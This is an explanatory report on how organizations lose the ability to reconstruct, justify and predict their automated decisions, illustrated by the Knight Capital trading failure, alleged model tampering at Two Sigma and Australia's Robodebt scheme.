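# Detecting when organizations can no longer explain their own automated decisions

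## What it means for an organization to understand its automated decisions

Banks, trading firms and public agencies use software to decide who gets a loan, which orders go to market and whose benefits stop. An automated decision is an outcome for a person, an order or an account that software produces or largely determines, using written rules or a statistical model. An official may still take part, for instance by entering a fact that the software then acts on, but the organization is responsible for the outcome either way. Some organizations have found, when a customer, a court or a regulator asked, that none of their staff could explain how the system reached its results or what authority supported them. This gap is hard to notice from inside because the software keeps running and most of its results look ordinary.

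### One stopped payment

Suppose a job seeker receiving unemployment payments is already in a penalty period when she misses a compulsory appointment, her third failure. An official finds her excuse inadequate and records the failure in a computer system, which immediately cancels her payment. The law used to say that the official "must" cancel the payment in such a case. The legislature has since changed "must" to "may", so somebody now has to consider whether cancellation suits the circumstances, but nobody has changed the software. The example is based on real cancellations in Australia, examined in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

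The claimant wants to know which appointment counted against her, whether anyone read her excuse, and what would have saved the payment. A tribunal wants to know who made the decision and under what power. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance for officials who commission new Australian federal laws, requires a provision that authorizes automated decisions to nominate a person, by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility. The tribunal can then identify who is responsible, but the nomination does not ensure that this person understands what the software did.

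An engineer would start with the version of the program that ran that day, the data it received, and the business rule it applied (an instruction that turns policy into an action, such as "cancel after a third failure"). She would also ask how many other people the same rule had affected.

### Three abilities

Institutional comprehension is an organization's ability to reconstruct, justify and predict its system's decisions using its own people and records. Reconstructing a decision means showing which inputs and steps produced it. Justifying it means naming the rule and the authority behind it. Predicting means saying what the system would do if the inputs changed. This is a working definition for this report, not a legal test or an established measure.

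The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, comes close to this definition. It calls for systems that let outsiders learn who made a decision, under what authority, and how, which covers reconstruction and justification. Prediction appears in the guide's checklist as "known outcome" testing, in which the staff responsible for the policy lead trials of the software on scenarios whose correct result they already know. This tests prediction only if staff work out the result before running the software, rather than running a changed case and reading off the answer.

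An organization can have some of these abilities and lack others. In the stopped payment, a competent engineer could probably reconstruct the decision within the hour, and could predict that every failure recorded in the same way would end the same way. But the organization could not justify the decision, because the law now requires a judgement that nobody made. An organization that looked for its authority for such a decision and found none would have a serious legal problem, but it would understand its system. It lacks understanding when it does not know whether it has that authority.

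The words "its own people and records" exclude outside help. An outside specialist can often reverse engineer a program, which means working out what it does from its code and outputs, but an organization that has to hire one lacks the ability at that moment. No single employee has to know everything, however. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 articles about the loss of understanding in software teams, most of them written by working software engineers. They treat one person's ignorance as harmless as long as someone else on the team has the missing knowledge and colleagues can get at it. They also judge understanding by the work it has to support. Staff who can answer a claimant's letter may still be unable to change a rule safely.

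### Simple rules and complex models

In a rule-based system, people write the conditions, such as cancelling a benefit after three failures with no accepted excuse. In a statistical model, developers choose past data, an outcome to estimate and a fitting procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers. Suppose a lender estimates the chance of default as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 4 × (debt as a share of income), and refuses anyone above 0.25. An applicant whose debt is half her income has z = −1 and p of about 0.27, so the lender refuses her. At a share of 0.4, p falls to about 0.20 and she gets the loan. Reconstruction and prediction take only arithmetic here. Justification differs from the benefits case because nobody wrote the 4. It is the value that best matched earlier borrowers, while the cut-off is a business choice. Machine-learning models can have millions of such numbers,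 and then no single number corresponds to a reason a person could give. Decisions made by rule-based systems and by statistical models both count as automated. The Australian information commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* recommends that agencies state publicly which types they use, from simple calculators to machine learning.

An organization can fail to understand the decisions of even very simple software if nobody recorded which section of the law a rule came from, or if the law changed and the rule wasn't updated. Simple rules also accumulate and interact. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that even if an agency publishes all its business rules, this doesn't show that its code applies them correctly in combination.

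An organization can also understand its decisions fairly well when it uses a complex model. If it has kept the model version and the inputs, it can rerun an old decision and get the same result. If it has recorded why it admitted each input, it can defend the model's design. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) gives the example of a credit model that learns to use the quality of a borrower's clothes. The correlation may be strong, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a careful review would reject the model. Even with these records and reviews, the organization may be unable to give an applicant a reason they can follow for a particular refusal. Kroll thinks that careful validation matters more than explaining each output, but validation may not satisfy an applicant who is owed reasons.

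### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot see or follow how it works. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, identified three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy among people who can see the workings but cannot read them, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. Burrell was writing about systems with social consequences, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. All three sources also occur inside organizations. A supplier can keep its method secret from the agency that bought it, a legal department may be unable to read code, and the people who trained a large model may be unable to follow how it works. The remedies have little in common. For example, ordering a supplier to disclose its code does not help a lawyer who cannot read it. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing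 and the Division of Labor* argues that the cause of opacity may vary with the context and the observer, and that policy should take this into account.

Kroll rejects scale and complexity as excuses for inscrutability. Whoever deploys a system must first judge it fit for some purpose, with reasons for that judgement and some measure of success. Outsiders can examine those reasons even when they cannot trace the mechanism. Aviation software is also complex, Kroll notes, yet it comes with robust guarantees. He therefore considers inscrutability a choice by the people who control a system, and thinks it is a category error to call it a property of the technology. He calls it malpractice when an organization cannot reproduce a result that it should be able to reproduce, because engineers can make any system's runs repeatable, including those of a system that uses random numbers.

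Kroll's argument is persuasive as an account of who is responsible, but weaker as a description of what an organization can do at a given time. If a system's builders could have made it understandable but did not, that possibility does not help their successors. Kroll holds that information about design decisions is always available, but he also concedes that for some systems the work of judging fitness exists only "at an informal level". Informal reasons are kept in conversations and people's memories, so an organization can lose them when people leave.

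### Naur's theory-building view

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had made that problem central a generation earlier. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers form while they write, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do a thing and also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is as it is, and how best to fit in a new demand. These abilities are close to reconstructing, justifying and predicting. In Naur's account, however, justification rests in the end on the programmer's own intuitive knowledge, whereas a public agency's justification has to rest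 on a law.

Naur argued that documents cannot carry all of this understanding because changing a program well requires seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He held that nobody can reduce such resemblances to written criteria, just as nobody can do so for the likeness between two faces or two tunes.

He offered two cases. In the first, a group that had written a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) gave it to a second group that wanted to extend it, along with annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice. Several times the second group proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, although the documents discussed at length the facilities they needed. The first group spotted these mistakes instantly. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without that advice, the original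 structure was still visible but useless under layers of additions. The second case was an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. Programmers who had worked with it since its design diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, while customers' programmers regularly got stuck despite having full documentation and guidance.

Naur therefore described a program as dead once the team that holds its theory dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone demands a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He wrote that reviving the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible", and he advised a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

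Two anecdotes are weak evidence for such a strong claim, and both concern repairing or extending large programs, which requires more understanding than explaining one past decision. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides some measured evidence from an experiment. In it, 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one small program by hand, produced another with an AI chat model, and read only the task description for a third. Without having mentioned that a test of understanding would follow, the experimenters planted faults in all three programs and asked participants to find them. Participants found 88.5 percent of the faults in code they had written, 80 percent in code they had prompted and 66.9 percent in code they had never seen. In the unseen code, about one in eight of the places they marked as faulty were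 correct, compared with one in forty in their own code.

Writing a program does seem to give people some knowledge of it that reading does not. It is unclear how far this result generalizes, because each task was a single short routine and the test came in the same session. Participants attributed 59.3 percent of the faults they found in their own code to remembering the original, and that kind of memory fades. People who had not written the code still found two thirds of the faults when given a description and four minutes.

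In interviews for *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026), the theory appeared to grow out of exchanges between people who knew the subject matter and people who knew the software, whereas Naur wrote as if it belonged to programmers. The same is surely true of a benefits system, where policy staff and lawyers understand parts of the theory that no programmer does.

### Can records carry enough?

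The main objection to Naur is that good records and tests are enough. Kroll notes that engineers often regard tests as the most up-to-date documentation of a system, because a test specifies what the program should do and anyone can run it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that agencies tie each business rule to the section of the law it came from, keep old versions of the rules in working order, and have the system generate an audit trail of every decision path. Traceability means having a recorded link of this sort between each step in the code and the policy and law that authorize it, so that either can be found from the other. With these records and tests, a newcomer could answer the tribunal about the stopped payment without having met any of the programmers. She would need only a correct account of the code and a valid source of authority, not the builders' original theory.

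This seems right for reconstruction, and mostly right for justification, provided someone keeps the links current. Tests help less than they seem to, because a test that expects cancellation after a third failure would have passed both the day before the law changed and the day after. Tavantzis and colleagues found engineers describing this problem, a loss of understanding that builds up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass.

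If Naur is right, an auditor should look at people: who built the system, who remains, and whether they can answer unprepared questions about it. If the objection is right, she can look at records and count the rules that carry a legal citation or the old decisions that still run. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues conceded that such metrics "measure the infrastructure for understanding" and not understanding itself. An auditor can test which view holds for a past decision by giving it and the records to a capable employee who did not build the system. The records were enough for that decision if the employee can explain it and say how a changed input would affect it, but not if only a veteran employee can.

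### Never there, lost, scattered or withheld

An organization that cannot answer may be in any of four conditions, and to a claimant they look the same.

An organization may never have understood its automated decisions. Kroll, for example, describes developers who apply learning software to data without considering what the results should capture. Or the organization may have lost its understanding because staff left, records decayed or people forgot, as with the forgotten code in the trading system of the US firm Knight Capital.

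An organization's understanding of its automated decisions may be scattered among teams, none of which has the whole picture. In 2022, a court-appointed expert, Daniel Garrie, asked Facebook for a full account of where personal data might be stored in about 55 of its subsystems. The Intercept (2022) reported that Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, replied that he did not believe any single person could answer, and that finding out would take a significant team effort. The dispute concerned stored data rather than decisions, but the problem is the same.

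Finally, people may understand an organization's automated decisions but withhold what they know from outsiders. Or their knowledge may never reach those inside who could act on it, as happened with the warnings about Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated the recovery of supposed welfare debts. When a lender gives a vague reason for refusing credit, the applicant cannot tell from the letter whether the lender is protecting its scoring method or does not understand it.

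The table lists evidence that would help distinguish the conditions. It is based on reasoning from the definitions, not on an established protocol.

| Condition | Records from the time of launch | People who worked on the system | Effect of more time or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never existed | No reasons for the design, no expected results | The builders cannot explain it either | Staff have to work out an account for the first time |
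| Lost | A sound account, often of an older version | Former staff can explain it, present staff cannot | Recalling former staff helps |
| Scattered | Partial accounts in several places | Each team explains its own part and guesses at the rest | A joint session produces the answer |
| Withheld | A full account that the organization holds back | Answers improve under oath or a promise of confidentiality | A binding order produces the answer quickly |

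Missing records are consistent with both an understanding that never existed and one that the organization lost. To tell these apart, an investigator needs evidence from an earlier period, such as an old correct answer to a complaint or a former employee who can still explain the rule. Scattered and withheld understanding are harder to distinguish, because an organization with something to hide has a reason to claim confusion. The account of the Facebook hearing in Schneier's *Facebook Has No Idea What Data It Has* (2022) mentions stonewalling, and Garrie insisted that someone must have a diagram. He could not determine which explanation was true by listening to the engineers. If the court had ordered the team effort that Zarashaw described, with a deadline, the result would have been informative whether or not the team succeeded.

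Claims of confidentiality can be tested in the same way. *Algorithmic opacity as a principal agent problem* argues that secrecy is justified in far fewer cases than people commonly assume, once disclosure can be partial, staged or limited to certain audiences. An organization that cites trade secrets can therefore explain its decisions to a regulator in private. If it agrees to do so and still has no explanation to give, confidentiality was not the reason it failed to provide one earlier.

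## Forgotten code in Knight Capital's trading system

Knight Capital Americas was a US broker-dealer, a firm that trades shares for its customers and on its own account. In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its order-routing software bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so they were never tested at trial, but they are specific enough for a reader to follow the failure step by step.

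### Parent orders, child orders and Power Peg

Knight's router, SMARS, received orders from other parts of the firm's trading platform and sent them to exchanges and other venues. An order that arrived at the router was called a parent order. One venue might not have enough shares available to fill it, so the router sent out one or more smaller child orders. It needed a running count of the shares traded so that it could stop once the parent order was filled.

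Power Peg was an old SMARS function that kept such a count. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the dead code on its live servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps so that it could be used for another application. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move. It could still send child orders, but it no longer had a working count to stop it. Because Knight no longer used Power Peg, the fault had no visible effect for seven years.

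The SEC did not publish the code, but a simplified example shows why the program never stopped sending orders. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares, and the program keeps sending child orders for 100 shares each while its count of shares bought is below 1,000. The working version adds each purchase to the count before checking it again. The defective version counts only once, before it has bought anything, so every later check uses a count of zero.

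| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Working version | Defective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Count is 100, so it continues | Count is 0, so it continues |
| 10 | 1,000 | Count is 1,000, so it stops | Count is 0, so it continues |
| 500 | 50,000 | Never gets this far | Count is 0, so it continues |

After 500 child orders, the customer has her 1,000 shares and Knight owns another 49,000. On 1 August, the defective code processed 212 parent orders and produced over 4 million executions, or completed trades, roughly 19,000 for each parent order. The average execution was about 100 shares, so at that rate the order for 1,000 shares would have led Knight to buy about 1.9 million. If the order had been to sell, Knight would have sold shares it did not have and would have had to buy them later at the market price.

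### How the old code came to run

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" sent an order through the new program on servers with the new code, but activated Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

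Reusing the flag was therefore safe only if every server had the new code. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for developing and installing code, but SMARS had none.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's order-handling system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but this information did not reach SMARS. In 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of stock in the other 74. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of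 the volume and the price moved by more than ten percent.

Most of Knight's controls against erroneous orders acted before an order reached SMARS, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. One control limited the price of each parent order to within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because they arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction.

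### What staff could see

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". They concerned a different set of orders, meant for trading before the opening, but the same incomplete installation had caused them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

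The SEC concluded that the e-mails gave Knight a chance to find and fix the fault in time. That is true, but the message was alarming only to someone who knew that the new code should have removed Power Peg from every server, so no server should have been reporting on it. To anyone else, "disabled" would have sounded reassuring, because Knight had retired the function nine years earlier.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. The extra 49,000 shares in the example above would have ended up there. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account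 collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new positions came from.

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. The firm had no procedure to guide staff in a serious incident, including on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a natural thing to try because undoing the latest change is often the quickest repair. But it made the problem worse. Those servers also had Power Peg on them, so incoming orders with the flag set now activated it there too.

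### What Knight did not know

The mistaken repair is the clearest evidence that Knight did not understand its router that morning. In the terms of the previous section, the staff could not predict how the system would respond to a change or reconstruct its decisions in time for the answer to be useful. However, enough evidence survived for the SEC to later trace the fault back through nine years of changes.

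It is less clear that Knight had forgotten the code, although people often describe the case that way. The developers of the new program planned to delete Power Peg and reused its flag, so somebody in 2012 knew that it existed and how orders activated it. But nobody seems to have known that it could no longer stop. No one had tested it since Knight moved the counter, so the firm may never have known this. The other knowledge was probably scattered, with the developers knowing about the flag, the technician knowing which servers he had updated, and senior staff watching the 33 Account. The SEC's findings do not mention programmers leaving the firm, so Knight is weak evidence that staff turnover destroys understanding.

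The copying mistake explains why the old code ran, but not why the code could not stop or why the staff spent 45 minutes failing to stop it. The SEC did think that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event, and a second technician could have compared the eight servers without knowing what Power Peg was.

The SEC also thought that a test in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Such a test would have needed a trial order and someone to count the results, not the deep knowledge that Naur thought only a program's builders could have. On this point the Knight case favours his critics, who think that good records and tests are enough. But someone first had to see a reason to test a function that the firm had stopped using two years before.

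### What the market access rule required

Knight was already legally required to examine its controls. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and firms had to comply from July 2011. The rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges and other trading venues. They must have controls that prevent erroneous or duplicate orders and block orders once the firm reaches a preset limit on its capital or a customer's credit. They must also keep a written description of these controls, review at least once a year how well they work, and have the chief executive certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

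The written description is supposed to help the regulator's examiners and the firm's reviewers. Knight's version was incomplete from the start. A draft from September 2011 left out the firm's Electronic Trading Group, which produced a significant share of its orders. The next draft, in January 2012, covered parts of that group but not the Lead Market Making desk. Knight added the desk only in July 2012, after several months of erroneous trades there. According to the SEC, reviewers had to spend significant time finding what was missing and correcting errors before they could evaluate any of the controls.

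When they reviewed controls before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department and other staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked as intended. They could not find missing controls this way, and they never considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Later reviews did not cover that possibility either, or how Knight installed code, or the unused code on its servers. Staff also disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed.

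Knight had also received a warning from another part of its business. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster recovery test, and the following Monday its Lead Market Making desk kept using the test data to quote prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist, but it did not ask whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

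In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certification, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule when it should have stated that the controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar error believed the same. Correct wording would have satisfied this part of the rule but would probably not have prevented the failure, because the certification was based on reviews that had never covered the relevant risk.

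Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant in a settlement that the SEC (2013) described as the first enforcement action under the rule. Daniel Hawke, who led the agency's Market Abuse Unit, said that firms should ask what would happen if each component of their systems malfunctioned. Answering that requires prediction in the sense used here, which goes further than a list of controls. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in a client alert, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so the order helped show how broadly the agency read it. The firm also noted that some findings, such as those on retesting unused code, resembled a separate regulation on critical systems that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted.

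That wider reading mattered because Power Peg was not a control, so a complete and accurate description of Knight's controls could have omitted it. An examiner would have found it only by asking what code was on the servers and whether anyone still knew what it did.

### Later failures, and the Two Sigma case

Firms have since formalized much of this, though not all of them have. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Most had documented procedures for deploying algorithms and complete inventories of their algorithms. But some had no formal deployment procedures, and staff at these firms were often confused about who was responsible for key steps. Some compliance staff also had a weak understanding of the controls, which fell short of an explicit requirement that UK firms ensure compliance staff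 have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms operate. The problem extends beyond specialist trading firms. Jakubowski's *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (November 2026) reported that the regulator had told wholesale banks to strengthen their controls after finding failures that led to unintended trading positions and undetected monitoring gaps.

A firm can also lose track of what its models do even when it approves them carefully. Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, uses statistical models to forecast the performance of securities and trade for its clients. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Jian Wu, who built models for the firm, secretly changed at least fourteen of them between November 2021 and August 2023. He presented their forecasts as unique, but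 the changes allegedly made the models copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. As a result, the firm bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies. The SEC estimates that this harmed certain clients by at least $165 million, which Two Sigma has repaid.

Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu changed the models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, after the firm had approved and released the models. It also alleges that he tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and that he made more changes to hide the earlier ones once the firm found out. The firm had paid him about $23 million for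 one year. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

In a separate settlement with Two Sigma, the SEC found that employees had recognized vulnerabilities in some of the firm's models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. All of Wu's alleged changes fell within that period. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The firm told InvestmentNews that it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and promptly compensated the affected clients (*NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*).

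Knight's staff did not know that Power Peg was running or that it was broken, and nobody was hiding it from them. If the allegations against Wu are true, however, at least one person at Two Sigma knew exactly how the models had changed and withheld that knowledge from his employer. The firm was also slow to deal with known weaknesses, which left it exposed.

In both cases, the software in use was not the software the firm had approved. Comparing the two versions would probably have exposed both Knight's eighth server and Two Sigma's altered parameters, as long as Wu could not also edit the approved copy. Without such a comparison, Two Sigma's problem was much harder to notice than Knight's. Power Peg left Knight with billions of dollars of unwanted stock within an hour. Two Sigma's altered models kept producing forecasts that resembled those of its other models, and the alleged changes continued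 for 21 months.

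## Robodebt and the warnings that were not acted on

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Unlike Knight and Two Sigma, which were running software they had not approved, Robodebt used software that mostly did what its designers wanted, but the law did not allow it. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, ran the scheme from 2015. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which contains the findings of a public inquiry, traces what officials in both departments had known. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a detailed summary of the report that the Attorney-General's Department wrote for other agencies.

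### How income averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients with part-time or casual work had to report their earnings for each one. The tax office had yearly figures from employers. Before Robodebt, DHS compared those figures with the reported earnings to choose cases for investigation. A compliance officer then reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies, often asking the recipient and the employer for more information.

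*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by an Australian judge (Kyrou, 2024), describes what replaced this review. DHS spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the person had to explain why. If they did not reply, or DHS found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed it had overpaid them, added a 10 percent recovery fee and began collecting the debt.

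Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her employer reports A$19,500 for the year, which averages A$750 a fortnight, so the system counts A$750 of income in each fortnight she was on benefits.

This example simplifies the real benefit rules by assuming a full benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. With an income of A$750, the benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × (750 − 150) = A$300.

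| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income | Benefit paid | Benefit after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$1,500 | A$750 | None claimed | None claimed |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$750 | A$600 | A$300 |

The system calculates that DHS overpaid her by A$300 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total of A$3,900. The recovery fee brings her debt to A$4,290, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this does not reduce the debt because she was not claiming benefits then.

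Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes. DHS had seldom used it before, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was accurate. According to the Royal Commission, a 2014 DHS analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out manually. Some of the differences may have been small, and some may have favoured the recipient, but the department knew before the launch that the method rarely gave the right amount.

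### What officials knew before the launch

The idea came from DHS's compliance staff, who were under pressure to find savings. In June 2014 they wrote that legislation was no obstacle, but they had misread the section of the Social Security Act they cited, which allows averaging only in specific circumstances. The two officials most involved were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew then that their plan was unlawful.

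When DSS officials heard about the plan that October, they objected in meetings where nobody took minutes. DSS lawyers then advised that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 DSS sent its objections to DHS. Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He also revised a draft brief for the social services minister, Scott Morrison, so that it no longer mentioned averaging or the need for new legislation.

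The brief that Morrison signed in February said that legislation would have to change but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. A proposal that mentioned neither point went to a Cabinet committee in March, and the committee approved it. The proposal promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

Two inquiries have disagreed about who was to blame. The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell and Kathryn Campbell, then the head of DHS, knew that the proposal would mislead Cabinet, and that Morrison allowed this by failing to ask an obvious question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined the conduct of six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they prepared the proposal, but that Morrison and Campbell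 had not. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators cannot be used in criminal proceedings.

A pilot in mid-2015 produced another warning. About 60 percent of the 2,600 recipients did not respond when DHS tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. DHS used averaging when people did not reply, so averaging would decide many cases and could hardly be called a last resort. Staff drafted a brief to Campbell about the results, but an e-mail that November recorded that it would not go to her. In the scheme's last three financial years, DHS used averaging to calculate between 52 and 66 percent of the debts.

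### Warnings from staff and lawyers

DHS staff first applied the method manually, and an online system took over in July 2016. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had already told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She later took her concerns to her director. In January 2017, while the scheme was under heavy public criticism, Campbell assured staff by e-mail that DHS had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor wrote to her the same day. The Royal Commission found that Campbell's assurance was false and that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

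Earlier that month Barry Jackson, who was running DHS in Campbell's absence, had asked for legal advice on averaging. DHS had been using the method on a large scale for 18 months without legal advice of its own on whether the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission found that Campbell stopped work on the advice because she feared it would expose the problem to the Ombudsman. DHS lawyers had by then produced only "weak" and "unconvincing" arguments for averaging, but their chief counsel, Annette Musolino, did not tell the department's executives this in writing.

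DHS responded to the criticism by changing the process. For example, it added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. This put a person back into the process but did not change the averaging method. By July 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

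In 2018 Renée Leon, Campbell's successor at DHS, read a summary of a critical tribunal decision and asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that the department had not. Leon asked again in person whether the program was lawful, and Musolino assured her it was. The Royal Commission found Musolino had no reasonable basis for this confidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that Musolino's conduct was not corrupt.

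DSS received its own warning in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz sent it draft advice on averaging. In the Royal Commission's view, the official who had arranged for the advice must have realized that it would be highly problematic for Campbell, who now ran DSS. DSS paid the invoice but never had the advice finalized, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

### How DHS handled its tribunal losses

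A person who disputed a debt could apply to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. The tribunal's first tier heard benefits cases in private, normally without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second review, and the tribunal usually published the outcome.

According to Kyrou, first-tier members questioned averaging as evidence of income or debt in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022, and accepted it in about 114. They therefore questioned it in roughly four out of five of these decisions. Officials in 2017 had fewer decisions to learn from, since some came after the scheme had ended, but the reasoning was available to them early.

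The most important decision came on 8 March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. He had asked DHS to answer questions of law. In its written reply, DHS skipped two of them and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law. He told DHS to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records.

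DHS lawyers reviewed the decision, found no error of law and did not appeal. The department then kept averaging other people's incomes and failed to tell tribunal members about the ruling in later cases. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who was in charge of appeals, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read the decision. She did send Musolino summaries of such cases, but nobody told the head of the department.

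DHS argued in its defence that it did not have to follow the tribunal members who rejected averaging, because other members disagreed with them. This argument has some merit, since members did reach different results. But the department could have settled the disagreement by seeking a second review, and it did not complete one for any of the cases it lost. In May 2018 a legal officer advised against pursuing an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. DSS discontinued the appeal.

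Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only 0.05 percent of the unlawful debts. People who appeal may have better cases than those who do not, so the tribunal's results could not show how many debts were wrong. However, Carney's reasoning applied to any debt that rested on averaged income alone, and DHS could have seen this by reading one decision.

### What the Ombudsman heard

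The Commonwealth Ombudsman began examining Robodebt in January 2017. DSS officials met his staff on 16 January and did not mention their 2014 legal advice. Two days later DSS asked one of the lawyers behind that advice to reconsider the question. Her new advice supported averaging as a "last resort". The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

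On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for its legal advice on averaging. The first draft of the reply included both the 2014 and the 2017 advice, but the version DSS sent on 23 February included only the favourable one. DHS had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed, which referred to new legislation, so the office asked again. DSS then sent both documents and said that DHS had taken DSS's concerns into account and "made adjustments to the process". The Royal Commission called this plainly false, since the scheme still relied on averaging.

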